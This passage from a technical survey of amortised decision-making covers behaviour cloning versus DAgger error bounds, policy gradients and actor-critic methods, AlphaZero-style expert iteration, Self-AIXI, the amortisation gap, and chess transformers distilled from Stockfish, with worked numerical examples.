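The loss is lowest at y = 0, which drives the robot into the pillar. Always steering −1 is a perfect policy, but its loss is 2, twice the minimum. More data or a larger network won't help, because the action that minimises the loss causes the collision.

One remedy is to divide the steering range into discrete options and train with cross-entropy. The network then learns to give left and right equal probability, and the robot samples one. A network that outputs a single bell curve doesn't solve the problem, because the best fit has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which puts 38 per cent of samples within 0.5 of centre. If the teacher is a program, the simplest remedy may be to make it break ties consistently, for instance by always passing on the left.

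Regression also ignores how much each error matters. When the parcel robot's battery is high, charging instead of delivering loses 5 in value, while the wrong choice on a low battery loses 1. A loss that counts mismatches treats these as equal. Amos makes the same point about continuous actions: two outputs equally far from y* can have very different costs, and although one could reweight the loss to reflect this, people often don't. A network that matches the teacher everywhere has no such problem, but a small policy usually has to be wrong somewhere. If the teacher also supplies action values, the designer can minimise the expected loss of value,

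$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a|s)\left[\max_{a'} Q(s,a') - Q(s,a)\right],$$

so that the network makes its errors where they are cheap.

### How copying errors add up

A cloned policy trains on states that the teacher reached, but when it runs, its own actions affect which states it reaches. After one mistake it may be in a state the teacher never reached, where its next action is more likely to be wrong too.

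Let ε be the average rate at which the clone disagrees with the teacher on the teacher's own states, and let T be the number of steps in an episode, each worth at most 1. The chance that the clone makes a mistake during an episode is at most εT, and a mistake can lose at most T, so the expected loss is at most εT². Some tasks come close to this bound. For example, a robot on a narrow ledge that earns 1 per step until its first mistake and nothing afterwards has an expected loss of about εT²/2 when εT is small.

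DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, changes where the training states come from:

1. Train a policy on the teacher's demonstrations.
2. Run that policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the teacher what it would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, retrain on all of it, and return to step 2.

The error rate ε now refers to states the learner itself visits. Let μ be the most that a single wrong action can cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. Adding up these costs over the learner's own episode gives a total loss of at most μεT. With ε = 0.0001 and μ = 2, the figures are:

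| | T = 100 | T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, upper bound εT² | 1 | 100 |
| Cloning on the ledge, exact | 0.50 | 48 |
| DAgger, upper bound μεT | 0.02 | 0.2 |

An episode ten times longer raises the cloning bound a hundredfold and the DAgger bound tenfold. But DAgger's advantage depends on μ being small. In the ledge example, no teacher can undo a fall, so μ is as large as T and DAgger's bound is also quadratic in T.

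DAgger also requires a teacher that can answer in any state the learner reaches. This is awkward for a human driver, who would have to give steering commands while the learner drives the car off the road. A planner can start from any state, so using one as the teacher adds only computation.

More recent theory suggests that cloning needs fewer demonstrations than the quadratic bound implies. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, point out that the standard argument joins two steps. With n demonstrated episodes and a set Π of candidate policies, ε is at most about log|Π|/n, and a given ε can cost up to εT². Each step is tight in the worst case, but it doesn't follow that both worst cases have to occur together. They analyse cloning with *log loss*, which maximises the probability the learned policy gives to the teacher's actions, and they study whole episodes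 rather than single steps. The relevant quantity is then the chance that an episode contains any mistake at all, and an episode with a mistake loses at most T. For a deterministic teacher, and a policy that uses the same parameters at every step, this gives a loss of order

$$\frac{T\,\log|\Pi|}{n}\quad\text{instead of}\quad\frac{T^2\,\log|\Pi|}{n}.$$

With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and T = 1,000, the new bound is 1.4, leaving out constants. The old bound is 1,382, which guarantees nothing because an episode can lose at most 1,000. Foster and colleagues also prove that DAgger and similar methods cannot improve on cloning with log loss without further assumptions about the policy class. When they cloned trained agents on a simulated walker and an Atari game, with reward scaled to be comparable across episode lengths, longer episodes didn't increase the reward lost.

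The first bound still holds. If ε on the teacher's states is all we know, the loss can be as large as in the ledge example. The result also has conditions, and the one most likely to fail here is that Π must contain the teacher's policy. A small network often cannot represent the policy of a deep search, and then some error remains however many demonstrations it is trained on. Foster and colleagues extend their guarantees to this case but do not study it thoroughly. They show that the quadratic dependence can be unavoidable for teachers that act randomly. They also expect querying the teacher to help in practice, for reasons that current theory is too coarse to capture. When the teacher is a program, DAgger remains the safer choice if the compute budget allows it.

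### Training on the objective itself

An agent can also train without a teacher's answers. In Amos's notation the loss is the average cost of the network's own output,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{obj}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(x)}\, f(\hat{y}_\theta(x);x).$$

This removes the averaging failure. Driving into the pillar is heavily penalised, so a network that starts slightly to the left of centre moves further left and settles on a safe route. But training can get stuck in a local optimum. If the route on the right is much shorter, a network that follows the gradient from the left may never find it.

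The simplest version needs the slope of f with respect to the action, but an agent in the real world usually observes only the rewards that follow what it did. A *policy gradient* estimates the slope from those. The agent samples actions from its policy and adjusts θ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\,\bigl(G_t - b(s_t)\bigr)\right],$$

where G_t is the total reward from step t onwards and b is a *baseline*, a number that doesn't depend on the action. Actions followed by more than the baseline become more probable.

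The main weakness is noise. Suppose the parcel robot has a low battery and charges with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), currently one half. Charging is worth 20 and delivering 19, so the true slope is p(1 − p)(20 − 19) = 0.25. Without a baseline, one sample gives an estimate of 0.5 × 20 = 10 if the robot charged and −0.5 × 19 = −9.5 if it delivered. These estimates average 0.25, but it takes about 1,500 samples for the typical error of their mean to fall to 0.25. Subtracting a baseline of 19.5 from each value makes both estimates exactly 0.25. Real returns also vary by chance, so a baseline never removes all the noise. Because the formula averages over the current policy's behaviour, the agent also has to collect fresh experience after each update or correct for the difference between the old and new policies.

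*Actor-critic* methods reduce the noise by learning an action-value function, the critic, and using it to train the policy, the actor. In DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a method for continuous actions such as torques, the actor maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_s\left[Q_\psi(s,\pi_\theta(s))\right],$$

and the critic learns from stored transitions by moving Q_ψ(s,a) towards r + γQ_ψ(s′, π_θ(s′)). The transitions may come from old versions of the policy, so the agent can use each of them many times.

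The actor is an amortised argmax. If the network could represent any function, maximising the average of Q_ψ(s,π_θ(s)) would make π_θ(s) the action that maximises Q_ψ(s,a) in every state. An actual network shares its parameters between states, so training lowers the value in some states to raise it more in others. The critic's target uses π_θ(s′) in place of the maximum over actions in the equation for Q*, which saves computation. If finding the best torque took 50 gradient steps, one training update on 256 stored transitions would need 12,800 evaluations of the critic to find the next actions, whereas the actor needs 256 runs.

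Soft actor-critic works similarly, but its actor outputs a probability distribution, and its training objective includes a bonus of α times the distribution's entropy, a measure of randomness. With a finite set of actions and a network of unlimited capacity, the best probabilities are proportional to exp(Q/α). For the robot's values of 20 and 19, the actor would choose charging 73 per cent of the time when α = 1 and 99.3 per cent when α = 0.2. Marino, Piché and colleagues (2020), in *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, observe that such an actor, which outputs the mean and variance of the action distribution, does the same job as the networks in amortised variational inference. They also note that an actor that outputs a single bell curve can cover only one of several good regions, so an agent that has settled on the left of the pillar explores little on the right.

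### How the actor exploits the critic

The actor maximises the learned value, so it tends to choose actions whose value the critic overestimates. Suppose ten actions are all worth exactly 20, and the critic's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is on average 21.5. The agent gains nothing by taking that action, but the critic's next target includes the extra 1.5. If new errors like these arose in every state at every update, with a discount factor of γ = 0.8, the overestimate b would grow to about 6.2, the solution of b = 0.8(b + 1.54).

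If an agent overestimates an action's value but keeps acting in the world, it eventually tries the action and corrects the estimate. It cannot do this when training on a fixed set of recorded transitions, so its policy may end up preferring actions that were never tested.

A common remedy trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates in the target. Marino and colleagues repeat an observation that this equals the mean of the two estimates minus their standard deviation, the case β = 1 of

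$$\hat{Q} = \mu_Q - \beta\,\sigma_Q .$$

For estimates of 21 and 19 it gives 19, and the penalty is largest where the critics disagree most. A larger β gives more protection against overestimation, but too large a β makes the values so pessimistic that training suffers. An amortised actor that maximises its critic more accurately can produce a worse policy, because it also becomes better at finding actions whose value the critic overestimates.

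### Letting search teach the network

A fixed teacher limits what cloning can achieve, and an actor can only be as good as its critic. *Expert iteration* avoids a fixed teacher by building a new one from the current network and a search procedure. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, works as follows:

1. Start with a network that outputs move probabilities π_θ(a|s) and a value V_θ(s), both initially random.
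2. Play games against itself. At each position, run Monte Carlo tree search with the network suggesting moves and valuing positions.
3. Convert the visit counts at the root into probabilities p(a), and choose the move from those.
4. When the game ends, label each of its positions with the final result z.
5. Train the network to reduce
$$\bigl(z - V_\theta(s)\bigr)^2 - \sum_a p(a)\log\pi_\theta(a|s).$$
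6. Return to step 2 with the improved network.

The second term distils the search into the network. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and 800 simulations visit them 200, 560 and 40 times. The targets are then 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05, and training towards them makes the second move the most probable. The cross-entropy starts at 1.09 and can fall to 0.75, its value when the network's probabilities equal the targets. The next search starts from the improved probabilities, so the same 800 simulations can examine promising lines more deeply.

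AlphaZero needs a perfect simulator, which a board game's rules provide. MuZero replaces the simulator with a learned model. One network turns the observation into an internal state, another predicts the next internal state and reward given an action, and a third outputs the policy and value. Training unrolls the model for several steps along a recorded game and adjusts all three networks to match the rewards, values and search probabilities at each step. Training does not require the model to reproduce the observations.

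Generating the loop's training data takes a lot of computation. A game of 80 moves with 800 simulations per move uses about 64,000 evaluations of the network and yields 80 training positions. The loop can also stall. If the value network is inaccurate for a type of position and the search isn't deep enough to expose the error, the search returns a misleading target, and the network is trained on it. AlphaZero adds random noise to the move probabilities at the root partly so that the search examines moves to which the network assigns low probability.

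Distribution shift can occur here too. In AlphaZero's training games, the search chooses the moves, so the network trains on positions that the search reached. If a designer then deploys the network without the search, it can reach positions unlike those it trained on, as the cloned policies described earlier can. The original form of expert iteration lets the network choose the moves and uses search only to label positions, which is closer to DAgger and better suited to a network that will act alone.

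### Predicting one's own actions instead of planning

Systems like MuZero repeatedly learn to predict their own improved choices. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) describes this process as successful but heuristically motivated, and examines whether it leads to optimal behaviour in an idealised agent derived from AIXI. AIXI is a theoretical agent that weighs all computable environments by their plausibility and plans exhaustively against the weighted mixture. No computer can run it, but researchers use it as a standard of optimal behaviour under uncertainty.

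Their agent, Self-AIXI, has a mixture ξ over possible environments and a second mixture ζ over possible policies, which serves as its prediction of its own behaviour. After a history h it takes the action

$$\arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a),$$

the best action on the assumption that afterwards it behaves as ζ predicts. It then updates ζ with the action it took. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes this as replacing planning entirely with an interaction between a self-model and a model of the environment. Self-AIXI still has to calculate the value of its predicted behaviour, which can be a large calculation, but it doesn't search for the best future behaviour.

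For example, suppose the parcel robot knows its environment and gives equal probability to following the optimal policy and to following one that always delivers. With a low battery, charging is worth 20 if it then follows the optimal policy and 18.4 if it then always delivers, an average of 19.2. Delivering is worth 19 or 17, an average of 18, so the robot charges. A robot that always delivers would not have charged, so this rules out the second policy, and from then on the robot predicts that it will follow the optimal one.

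Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance converges to AIXI's, under three assumptions:

- The true environment belongs to the class that ξ covers.
- Self-AIXI's own policy belongs to the class that ζ covers. This is demanding, because that policy is itself defined in terms of ζ.
- The agent is "sensible off-policy". Roughly, take the shortfall between the best achievable value and the value of the predicted behaviour. The shortfall after the action that makes it largest must on average be less than 1/γ times the shortfall after the action the agent takes.

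They conjectured that the third assumption holds except for some exotic classes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) disproved this. Even when the first two assumptions hold, there is a computable environment and a simplicity-based prior with which Self-AIXI never converges to the best response to its own beliefs. The same is true of any agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead and relies on self-prediction after that.

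In an invented example of how such an agent can get stuck, an agent in a hall earns 1 per step by staying, or 0 by entering a side room. In the room it can collect 10 or leave with nothing, and either choice returns it to the hall. With γ = 0.8, staying for ever is worth 5 and repeatedly fetching the 10 is worth about 22. But the agent has only ever stayed, and its self-model gives a 5 per cent chance that it would collect the 10. Entering then appears to be worth 0.8 × (0.05 × 14 + 0.95 × 4) = 3.6, which is less than 5, so it stays. It would collect the 10 if it entered, but it never enters and so never corrects the prediction. The agent's predicted value is below the best achievable value by about 23 in the room and 17 in the hall, a ratio of 1.35, which is above the limit of 1/γ = 1.25. Planning two steps ahead solves this case, but for any fixed number of steps, the agent could still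 get stuck if the corridor to the reward were long enough.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, repair the proof by making Self-AIXI take a random action with a small probability τ. The agent in the hall would then sometimes enter the room and observe itself collecting the 10. They prove, without the third assumption, that this version eventually comes within a tolerance of optimal that depends on τ. They also construct an agent that has no environment model and directly predicts the return that will follow each action. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.8 and a tolerance of 0.1, their theorem for that agent allows at most one random action in 500.

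The second assumption remains, and the known way to satisfy it uses *reflective oracles*, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that consult the same oracle. Permanent exploration also has a drawback that the optimality result doesn't measure, because the result compares the agent only with the best it could do from the situation it has reached. Catt and colleagues had chosen a weaker standard than asymptotic optimality partly because, according to earlier work, agents that meet the stronger one are certain to die.

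For practical training, the theory supports self-prediction only when something keeps testing the actions that the self-model rates as unlikely. Catt and colleagues ran a computable approximation in five small environments, using a compression-based predictor and tree search to estimate values. It beat a similar approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two. This is encouraging, but the test is too small to show how the method scales.

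### Training a network whose output will be refined

If the agent has enough computation to run a few optimisation steps per decision, training can take them into account. The simplest approach is to train an ordinary policy and use its output as the starting point for these steps, called a *warm start*. Semi-amortised training instead applies the loss after these steps and backpropagates the error through them to the network.

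Training through the optimiser's steps and training by regression can put different demands on the network. Suppose a controller sets two torques, and the cost function has a curvature of 10 in the first and 1 in the second. With a step size of 0.1, one gradient step removes all the error in the first torque and a tenth of the error in the second. After five steps, 59 per cent of the second error remains. A network trained through those steps can use its capacity on the second torque, because the steps correct any error in the first. Training a warm-start network by regression penalises errors in both torques equally. Amos reports that a comparison of the two approaches in variational inference found the end-to-end signal helpful, though the choice between them remains a research question.

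Training through K steps requires the derivative

$$D_\theta\,\hat{y}^K = \prod_{k=0}^{K-1}\left(I - \alpha\nabla_y^2 f(\hat{y}^k;x)\right),$$

here for the simple case in which θ is itself the starting point. It contains the second derivatives of the cost at every step. Programs avoid building these matrices in full, but training still takes more computation and memory than for a fully amortised policy. A cheaper approximation treats the product as the identity, which works well in some applications. The designer can also apply the loss to every intermediate output with weights w_k instead of only to the last. That suits a robot that may have to act before the refinement finishes, since the early outputs then have to be usable too.

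Marino and colleagues replace the fixed gradient step with a learned one. For a set number of rounds, their network takes the state, the current parameters λ of the action distribution and the gradient of the objective, and outputs new values of λ. Starting from different random values, it can reach different good actions in the same state, so an agent could find both routes round the pillar. The method needs a critic or a differentiable model whenever the agent acts, and a stronger optimiser also exploits the critic's errors more. With the usual β = 1, the learned values were more inflated than with an ordinary actor, so Marino and colleagues raised β to 2.5 to keep training stable.

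## Measuring the gap to per-decision optimisation

A trained policy usually does somewhat worse than optimising every decision afresh. The difference in a single state s is the *amortisation gap*,

$$g(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,\pi(s)),$$

which is the value an agent loses if it takes the policy's action once and acts perfectly afterwards. An agent that keeps following the policy can lose more at every later step. Its total loss is V\*(s) − V^π(s), where V^π is the expected return from following π throughout. The *performance difference lemma* connects the two quantities:

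$$V^*(s_0) - V^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t g(s_t)\right].$$

Suppose one agent follows π for t steps and then acts optimally, while another follows π for t + 1 steps first. They differ only in how they choose the action at step t, where following π lowers expected return by γᵗ times the average gap at that step. Adding these losses over every t gives the total difference in expected return between acting optimally throughout and always following π.

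The parcel robot that always delivers has a gap of 0 when its battery is high and 1 when it is low. If the battery starts low, it is low with probability ½ at each later step, so the discounted number of visits to the low state is 1 + ½(0.8 + 0.64 + …) = 3. The lemma therefore gives a loss of 3, which matches the fall from 20 to 17 found earlier.

The sum uses the states the policy itself reaches. Averaging gaps over the teacher's states gives a different number, for the same reason that copying errors compound. *Amortized Feedback Planning* (Huh, 2026) proves a version of the identity for a fixed number of steps. This version compares any two policies, taking the states from one and the action values from the other.

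The lemma also limits how much an inaccurate value network can cost. Suppose an agent has an exact model and an estimate V̂ that is within ε of V\* in every state, and it takes the action with the highest expected r + γV̂(s′). The errors can raise the chosen action's score by at most γε and lower the best action's score by at most γε, so the gap in any state is at most 2γε. Summing over time gives

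$$V^*(s) - V^{\pi}(s) \le \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 1.98, or 198 times the error in the estimate. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no state can have a value above 100, so the bound is about 2 per cent of the largest possible value.

Actual losses are often far smaller than the bound. The parcel robot on a low battery still correctly chooses to charge if it underestimates the high state and overestimates the low one by less than 1.25. Just above 1.25, it delivers instead and loses 3, while the bound is 10. The bound covers the case where the errors in every state fall in the most harmful direction, and it shrinks if the agent looks several steps ahead before using the estimate. A designer cannot get ε from a test set, because ε is the largest error over all states and a test measures the average error over some of them.

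### Splitting the loss into parts

Knowing the total doesn't tell a designer what to fix. Write J for the expected return from the starting states, with J\* for perfect play, J_T for the teacher and J_π for the trained policy. Two hypothetical policies go in between: the best copy of the teacher that uses only the policy's input (J_I), and the best copy that the chosen network can represent (J_F). Then

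$$J^* - J_\pi = (J^*-J_T) + (J_T-J_I) + (J_I-J_F) + (J_F-J_\pi).$$

| Part of the loss | Term | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher error | J\* − J_T | Solve a small version exactly, or compare the teacher with a planner that has far more computation |
| Information missing from the input | J_T − J_I | Add the missing input and retrain; check how often the teacher answers identical inputs differently |
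| Limits of the function class | J_I − J_F | Train larger or differently built networks until the training loss stops falling |
| Imperfect fitting | J_F − J_π | Train for longer and on more data; compare the loss on training and unseen states |

Only the teacher and the trained policy can be run, so the last three terms are hard to separate in practice. A high training loss can mean that no parameter setting fits, or that the optimiser failed to find one that does. Terms can also be negative. For example, a student that averages over a teacher's random errors may play better than the teacher.

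### Stockfish copied into a network

In chess, a designer can measure the total loss directly by having the policy play its teacher. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess program, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in every position from ten million human games. At 50 milliseconds per move, the 15.3 billion estimates took the equivalent of 24 years on one processor. Their dataset, ChessBench, also includes separate test games and 10,000 puzzles.

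Ruoss and colleagues trained transformers of up to 270 million parameters on these labels. The network receives a text description of the board and one candidate move, and predicts which of 128 equal bins the winning percentage falls into. To choose a move, the agent runs the network on every legal move, typically about 30, and plays the one with the highest expected percentage. It never looks further ahead, but it still compares moves at each decision and depends on a separate program to list the legal ones. When they let the agent rank illegal moves as well, its first choice was legal in at most 10.5 per cent of positions, because training had never covered illegal moves.

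In a tournament with 400 games for each pair of programs, the largest network reached an Elo rating of 2299 and its teacher reached 2711. Stockfish reached 2935 when it spent 1.5 seconds on one ordinary search of the position, about as long as the teacher takes to examine every move separately. A player rated D points below its opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)) per game, counting a draw as half a point.

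| | Rating difference | Expected score of the weaker side |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher against one ordinary search | 224 | 22% |
| Network against teacher | 412 | 8.5% |
| Network against one ordinary search | 636 | 2.5% |

These scores are approximate, since each rating has an error of 15 to 23 points and the rating program handles draws in a more complicated way. The loss is easier to divide in Elo because rating differences add up, unlike expected scores. Teacher error accounts for at least 224 of the 636 points, and the true figure is higher because play rated 2935 is not perfect. The teacher has to spend 50 milliseconds on every move, including hopeless ones, whereas an ordinary search concentrates on the promising ones.

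A better teacher might not have produced a better network, though. In trials with a 9-million-parameter network trained on a tenth of the games, giving Stockfish ten times as long to compute each label changed puzzle accuracy from 84.0 to 83.3 per cent. Label errors evidently did not limit the accuracy of a network that size.

The other 412 points come from the network, its training and its input. Growing the network from 9 to 136 million parameters added 234 points, and doubling it to 270 million added another 40. Against bots on the website Lichess, the same two steps added 102 and then 143 points, so only the first set of results suggests diminishing returns. The second step also doubled the number of layers from 8 to 16, so its gains cannot be attributed to size alone. In the small trials, with the parameter count held fixed, puzzle accuracy rose from 54.7 per cent with 2 layers to 81.3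 with 16, then fell to 79.5 with 32. A convolutional network with a similarly plain design reached only 17.3 per cent, although Ruoss and colleagues did not tune it much.

None of the three large networks overfitted, and the bigger ones had lower losses on both training and test positions. This suggests that the function class or the optimisation limited them more than a shortage of data did. The mixture of training positions still had a large effect. In a small trial, sampling each distinct position equally often gave 83.3 per cent on the puzzles, while sampling positions as often as they occur in real games, which repeats the openings many times, gave 49.9 per cent.

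### What the network learns to predict

Ruoss and colleagues compared three training targets: the value of each move, the value of the position, and only the teacher's best move (behavioural cloning). The ratings in each column below are relative to that column's cloned policy.

| Target | Same games | Same number of labels (40 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Action values | +492 | +252 |
| State values | +257 | +264 |
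| Best move only | 0 | 0 |

Training on action values looks far better when the games are the same, but it also provides about 29 times as many labels. With equal numbers of labels, it does no better than training on state values. Cloning is worse in both comparisons, probably because its labels contain nothing about the other moves. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that training on the teacher's full distribution over moves would close most of that gap.

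For the same number of labels, cloning labels take about 29 times as much Stockfish time as state-value labels, because finding the best move in this dataset requires valuing every legal move. Once trained, the cloned policy needs less computation per decision, since it runs the network once, while the state-value policy runs it once per legal move.

How often a network matches its teacher's choices is a poor guide to its strength. Even the action-value network in the small trials picked Stockfish's best move in only 63 per cent of test positions, but many of the mismatches must be nearly harmless. Puzzle accuracy can also mislead. The 270-million-parameter network solved 95.4 per cent of the puzzles and AlphaZero with search solved 95.6 per cent, yet AlphaZero's rating was 171 points higher, so the network would be expected to score only 27 per cent of the points against it.

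### Failures to finish a game

If the same position occurs three times in a chess game, a player can claim a draw. The network's input describes the current board and almost none of the game's history. A winning position has a value of perhaps 95 per cent when it is new but 50 per cent when it has already occurred twice, and the network has to give it the same value in both cases. Ruoss and colleagues added a check that sets a move's value to 50 per cent if it would complete the third repetition, but the agent still cannot anticipate a forced repetition. They did not retrain the network with the history included, so nobody knows how many of the 412 points this missing information accounts for.

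A different defect makes the agent dither in positions it has clearly won. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves to mate, but Ruoss and colleagues convert every such report to 100 per cent, so mate in three and mate in five have the same label. The agent may start on one winning plan, switch to another on the next move, and eventually draw or blunder. According to the labels, each of its moves has a gap of zero, but the labels are accurate only if the player goes on to finish the game, and this agent may not. A larger network trained on the same labels would dither too. Discounting by 0.99 per move would break the tie, making mate in three worth 0.970 and mate in five 0.951.

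When all of the top five moves scored above 99 per cent, the agent that played on Lichess used Stockfish to choose among them, so it did rely on search in won positions.

This may partly explain why the same network earned a grandmaster-level Lichess rating of 2895 in 174 fast games against people, but only 2299 in 228 games that were almost all against bots. People tend to resign lost positions, while bots play on, which gives the agent more chances to make a mistake. Ruoss and colleagues also suggest that people's and bots' ratings may not be comparable, since the two groups seldom play each other, and that bots punish tactical mistakes more reliably. Strong players who reviewed the games found that most losses to bots came from a single tactical blunder in the game. By the performance difference lemma, a policy's loss depends on the states it reaches, and in a game the opponent's moves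 partly determine those states.

### One network with and without search

AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same method, allow the gap to be measured more directly, because their versions with and without search use the same network. The tournament included three versions of each: one that plays the move to which the policy network gives the highest probability, one that evaluates the position after every legal move, and one that runs 400 simulations of Monte Carlo tree search.

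| | Policy network only | Value network on every move | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Without search, Leela's policy network is rated 566 Elo points below the full program, which gives it an expected score of about 4 per cent against it. AlphaZero's is rated 693 points below, for an expected score of about 2 per cent. Comparing every legal move recovers 126 of those points for Leela and 215 for AlphaZero. Neither program learned from Stockfish, and both take the game's history as input, so their ratings are not a clean test of ChessBench's training method.

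Such comparisons depend heavily on implementation. Leela took 4 milliseconds with the policy network alone, 117 to value every move and 116 for the full search, while the 270-million-parameter transformer took 57. The value version of Leela ran the network on one move at a time, so here the full search took no longer and scored 440 points more.

These networks were surpassed within the year. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, trained a transformer with 243 million parameters on 500 million games that an older network had played against itself with search. They rated it by playing 1,000 games against ChessBench's largest network, whose rating they fixed at 2299. The new network reached 2347 with one evaluation per decision and 2385 when it valued every legal move. The single evaluation takes 12.8 billion arithmetic operations, against 427 billion for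 a decision by the ChessBench agent. (Their ratings for AlphaZero are about 150 points below those in the table above, so only the comparison they played directly is safe to use.)

Part of the improvement came from the function class. Monroe and Chalmers let each layer learn how any two squares relate, which suits chess because a bishop's diagonal matters more than distance. In a network of 6 million parameters, this raised move-prediction accuracy by 1.83 percentage points over the standard position encoding, while doubling the network's size added about 1.5. But the new network was also trained with a different teacher and on far more games, so its rating cannot be used to determine how much of ChessBench's 412 points came from architecture.

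Per-decision search can also perform worse than an amortised policy. In one computer championship game, Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and evaluated its own as clearly winning, and its evaluations showed a large advantage for over 100 moves. The game was a draw because the opponent had built a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side cannot break. Monroe and Chalmers' network assigned 93 per cent probability to the only move that held the draw, and predicted that a draw was by far the most likely result.

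### Gaps measured with a learned critic

A robot's designer often has only a learned value function with which to measure the gap, whereas a chess game has a result that anyone can check. Marino and colleagues used a learned objective to estimate the amortisation gap for simulated runners and hoppers. They took 100 states that a trained agent had reached. In each state, they started from the action distribution that the agent's network proposed and improved it with 100 gradient steps on the learned objective. The estimated gap is the resulting increase in that objective. It includes the effect of the network's mistakes but not any loss from restricting the distribution to a single bell curve, because the improved distribution is also a single bell curve.

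Errors in the critic affect the estimate. Suppose the critic values the network's action at 20 and the optimised action at 20.6, while their true values are 20 and 19.8. The measured gap is 0.6, but switching to the optimised action lowers the true value by 0.2. Marino and colleagues started from the network's own output because a critic is usually most accurate near the current policy. That reduces the bias, but gradient steps from there may never reach a better action in a different region.

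Running the optimised actions in the environment is a better test. When Marino and colleagues gave an ordinary actor 50 extra gradient steps per decision, its performance did not noticeably change. Their iterative policy, which refines its own output over five rounds, had a lower estimated gap on average than an ordinary actor. Five more rounds at test time lowered the estimated gap further, but the agent's performance stayed about the same overall and fell slightly on two tasks.

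Refinement was more useful during training, where the iterative policy matched or beat the ordinary actor on every task. This is apparently because more accurate optimisation leads the agent to try actions the critic rates highly, and the results then correct the critic's estimates. Part of the benefit came from finding several good actions in one state. When Marino and colleagues gave an ordinary actor a more flexible distribution, it caught up on two of the three tasks tested. So a small gap at the end of training does not show that the gap did no harm earlier.

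### Amortised planners in 2026

*LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026) amortises planning itself by training a network to propose a sequence of actions towards a goal image and then revise it three times. Before each revision, a fixed world model predicts where the current plan leads, and the network uses the remaining distance to the goal to correct it. The comparison planner uses the *cross-entropy method* (CEM), which samples many plans, keeps the best, and samples again around those. LePlanner requires 20 predictions per plan, compared with 45,000 for CEM (300 samples × 30 rounds × 5 steps).

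The tasks are moving through a doorway (TwoRooms), pushing a T-shaped block into place (PushT), setting the joints of an arm (Reacher) and moving a cube with a robot arm (Cube). Each plan has five blocks of actions, and the agent can replan after one block or carry out all five before replanning.

| | Success, replanning after 1 block | Success, after 5 blocks | Times faster than CEM (1 block / 5 blocks) |
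|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRooms | 100% | 100% | 49 / 17 |
| PushT | 94% | 88% | 36 / 7 |
| Reacher | 100% | 100% | 18 / 4 |
| Cube | 82% | 92% | 9 / 3 |

The saving in time is much smaller than the 2,250-fold saving in predictions, presumably because a graphics processor evaluates CEM's samples in parallel. The comparison tests only one CEM budget, and a smaller one might have worked nearly as well, which would narrow the difference in computation.

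The fairness of the success-rate comparison depends on how often CEM replans. On PushT, CEM succeeds in 34 per cent of trials when it replans after every block, but in 90 per cent when it carries out the whole plan, which is level with LePlanner. An early version of LePlanner had the same weakness, succeeding in 52 per cent of trials when it replanned after every block and 88 per cent when it carried out the whole plan. Bansal and colleagues traced this to an objective that scored only the distance to the goal at the end of the plan. If the goal is one block away, a plan that reaches it immediately scores the same as one that reaches it in the fifth block, so an agent that replans after each block can keep choosing the slower plan and never arrive. They fixed this by scoring the distance at the time when the goal occurred in the training data. The similar pattern suggests that CEM's low figure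 has the same cause. If so, it reflects a poorly chosen objective and is only weak evidence about search.

Bansal and colleagues report that their headline success rate of 98 per cent on PushT is the best of eleven sets of trials, which averaged 94.5 per cent. With 50 trials per task, they treat differences below about eight percentage points as noise. The advantage on Cube is better supported because LePlanner beat CEM by 12 to 24 points over six sets of trials. On PushT, the results suggest that LePlanner has similar success to CEM with less computation per decision.

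Huh studies agents that cannot observe the full state and must act on a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible states. The method starts with a policy already trained through a simulator and corrects it by working backwards from the last decision. At a sample of beliefs, it simulates the rest of the task, using the corrected rules for later steps, and calculates how the total cost changes with the current action. It adjusts the action to lower that cost and keeps the change only if fresh simulations confirm the reduction. Finally, it fits a function to the corrected actions, so the finished agent only updates its belief and evaluates that function.

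The comparison planner is stronger than usual because it optimises rules for responding to future observations, while simpler planners optimise a fixed sequence of actions. The table gives average costs, so lower is better.

| | Original policy | Corrected policy | Feedback planner | Corrected policy's extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, mild penalties | 1.698 | 1.656 | 1.653 | 0.1% |
| Steering, uneven penalties | 2.221 | 2.150 | 2.139 | 0.5% |
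| Docking, regular noise | 0.860 | 0.822 | 0.836 | −1.6% |
| Docking, late noise | 4.093 | 4.025 | 3.954 | 1.8% |
| Two-link robot arm | 6.772 | 6.678 | 6.290 | 6.2% |

The corrected policy beats the planner on regular docking because the planner is not optimal either. It searches only a restricted family of future rules and has a limited budget. On the arm, the policy still does clearly worse than the planner, reaching its target in 59 per cent of episodes compared with 66 per cent.

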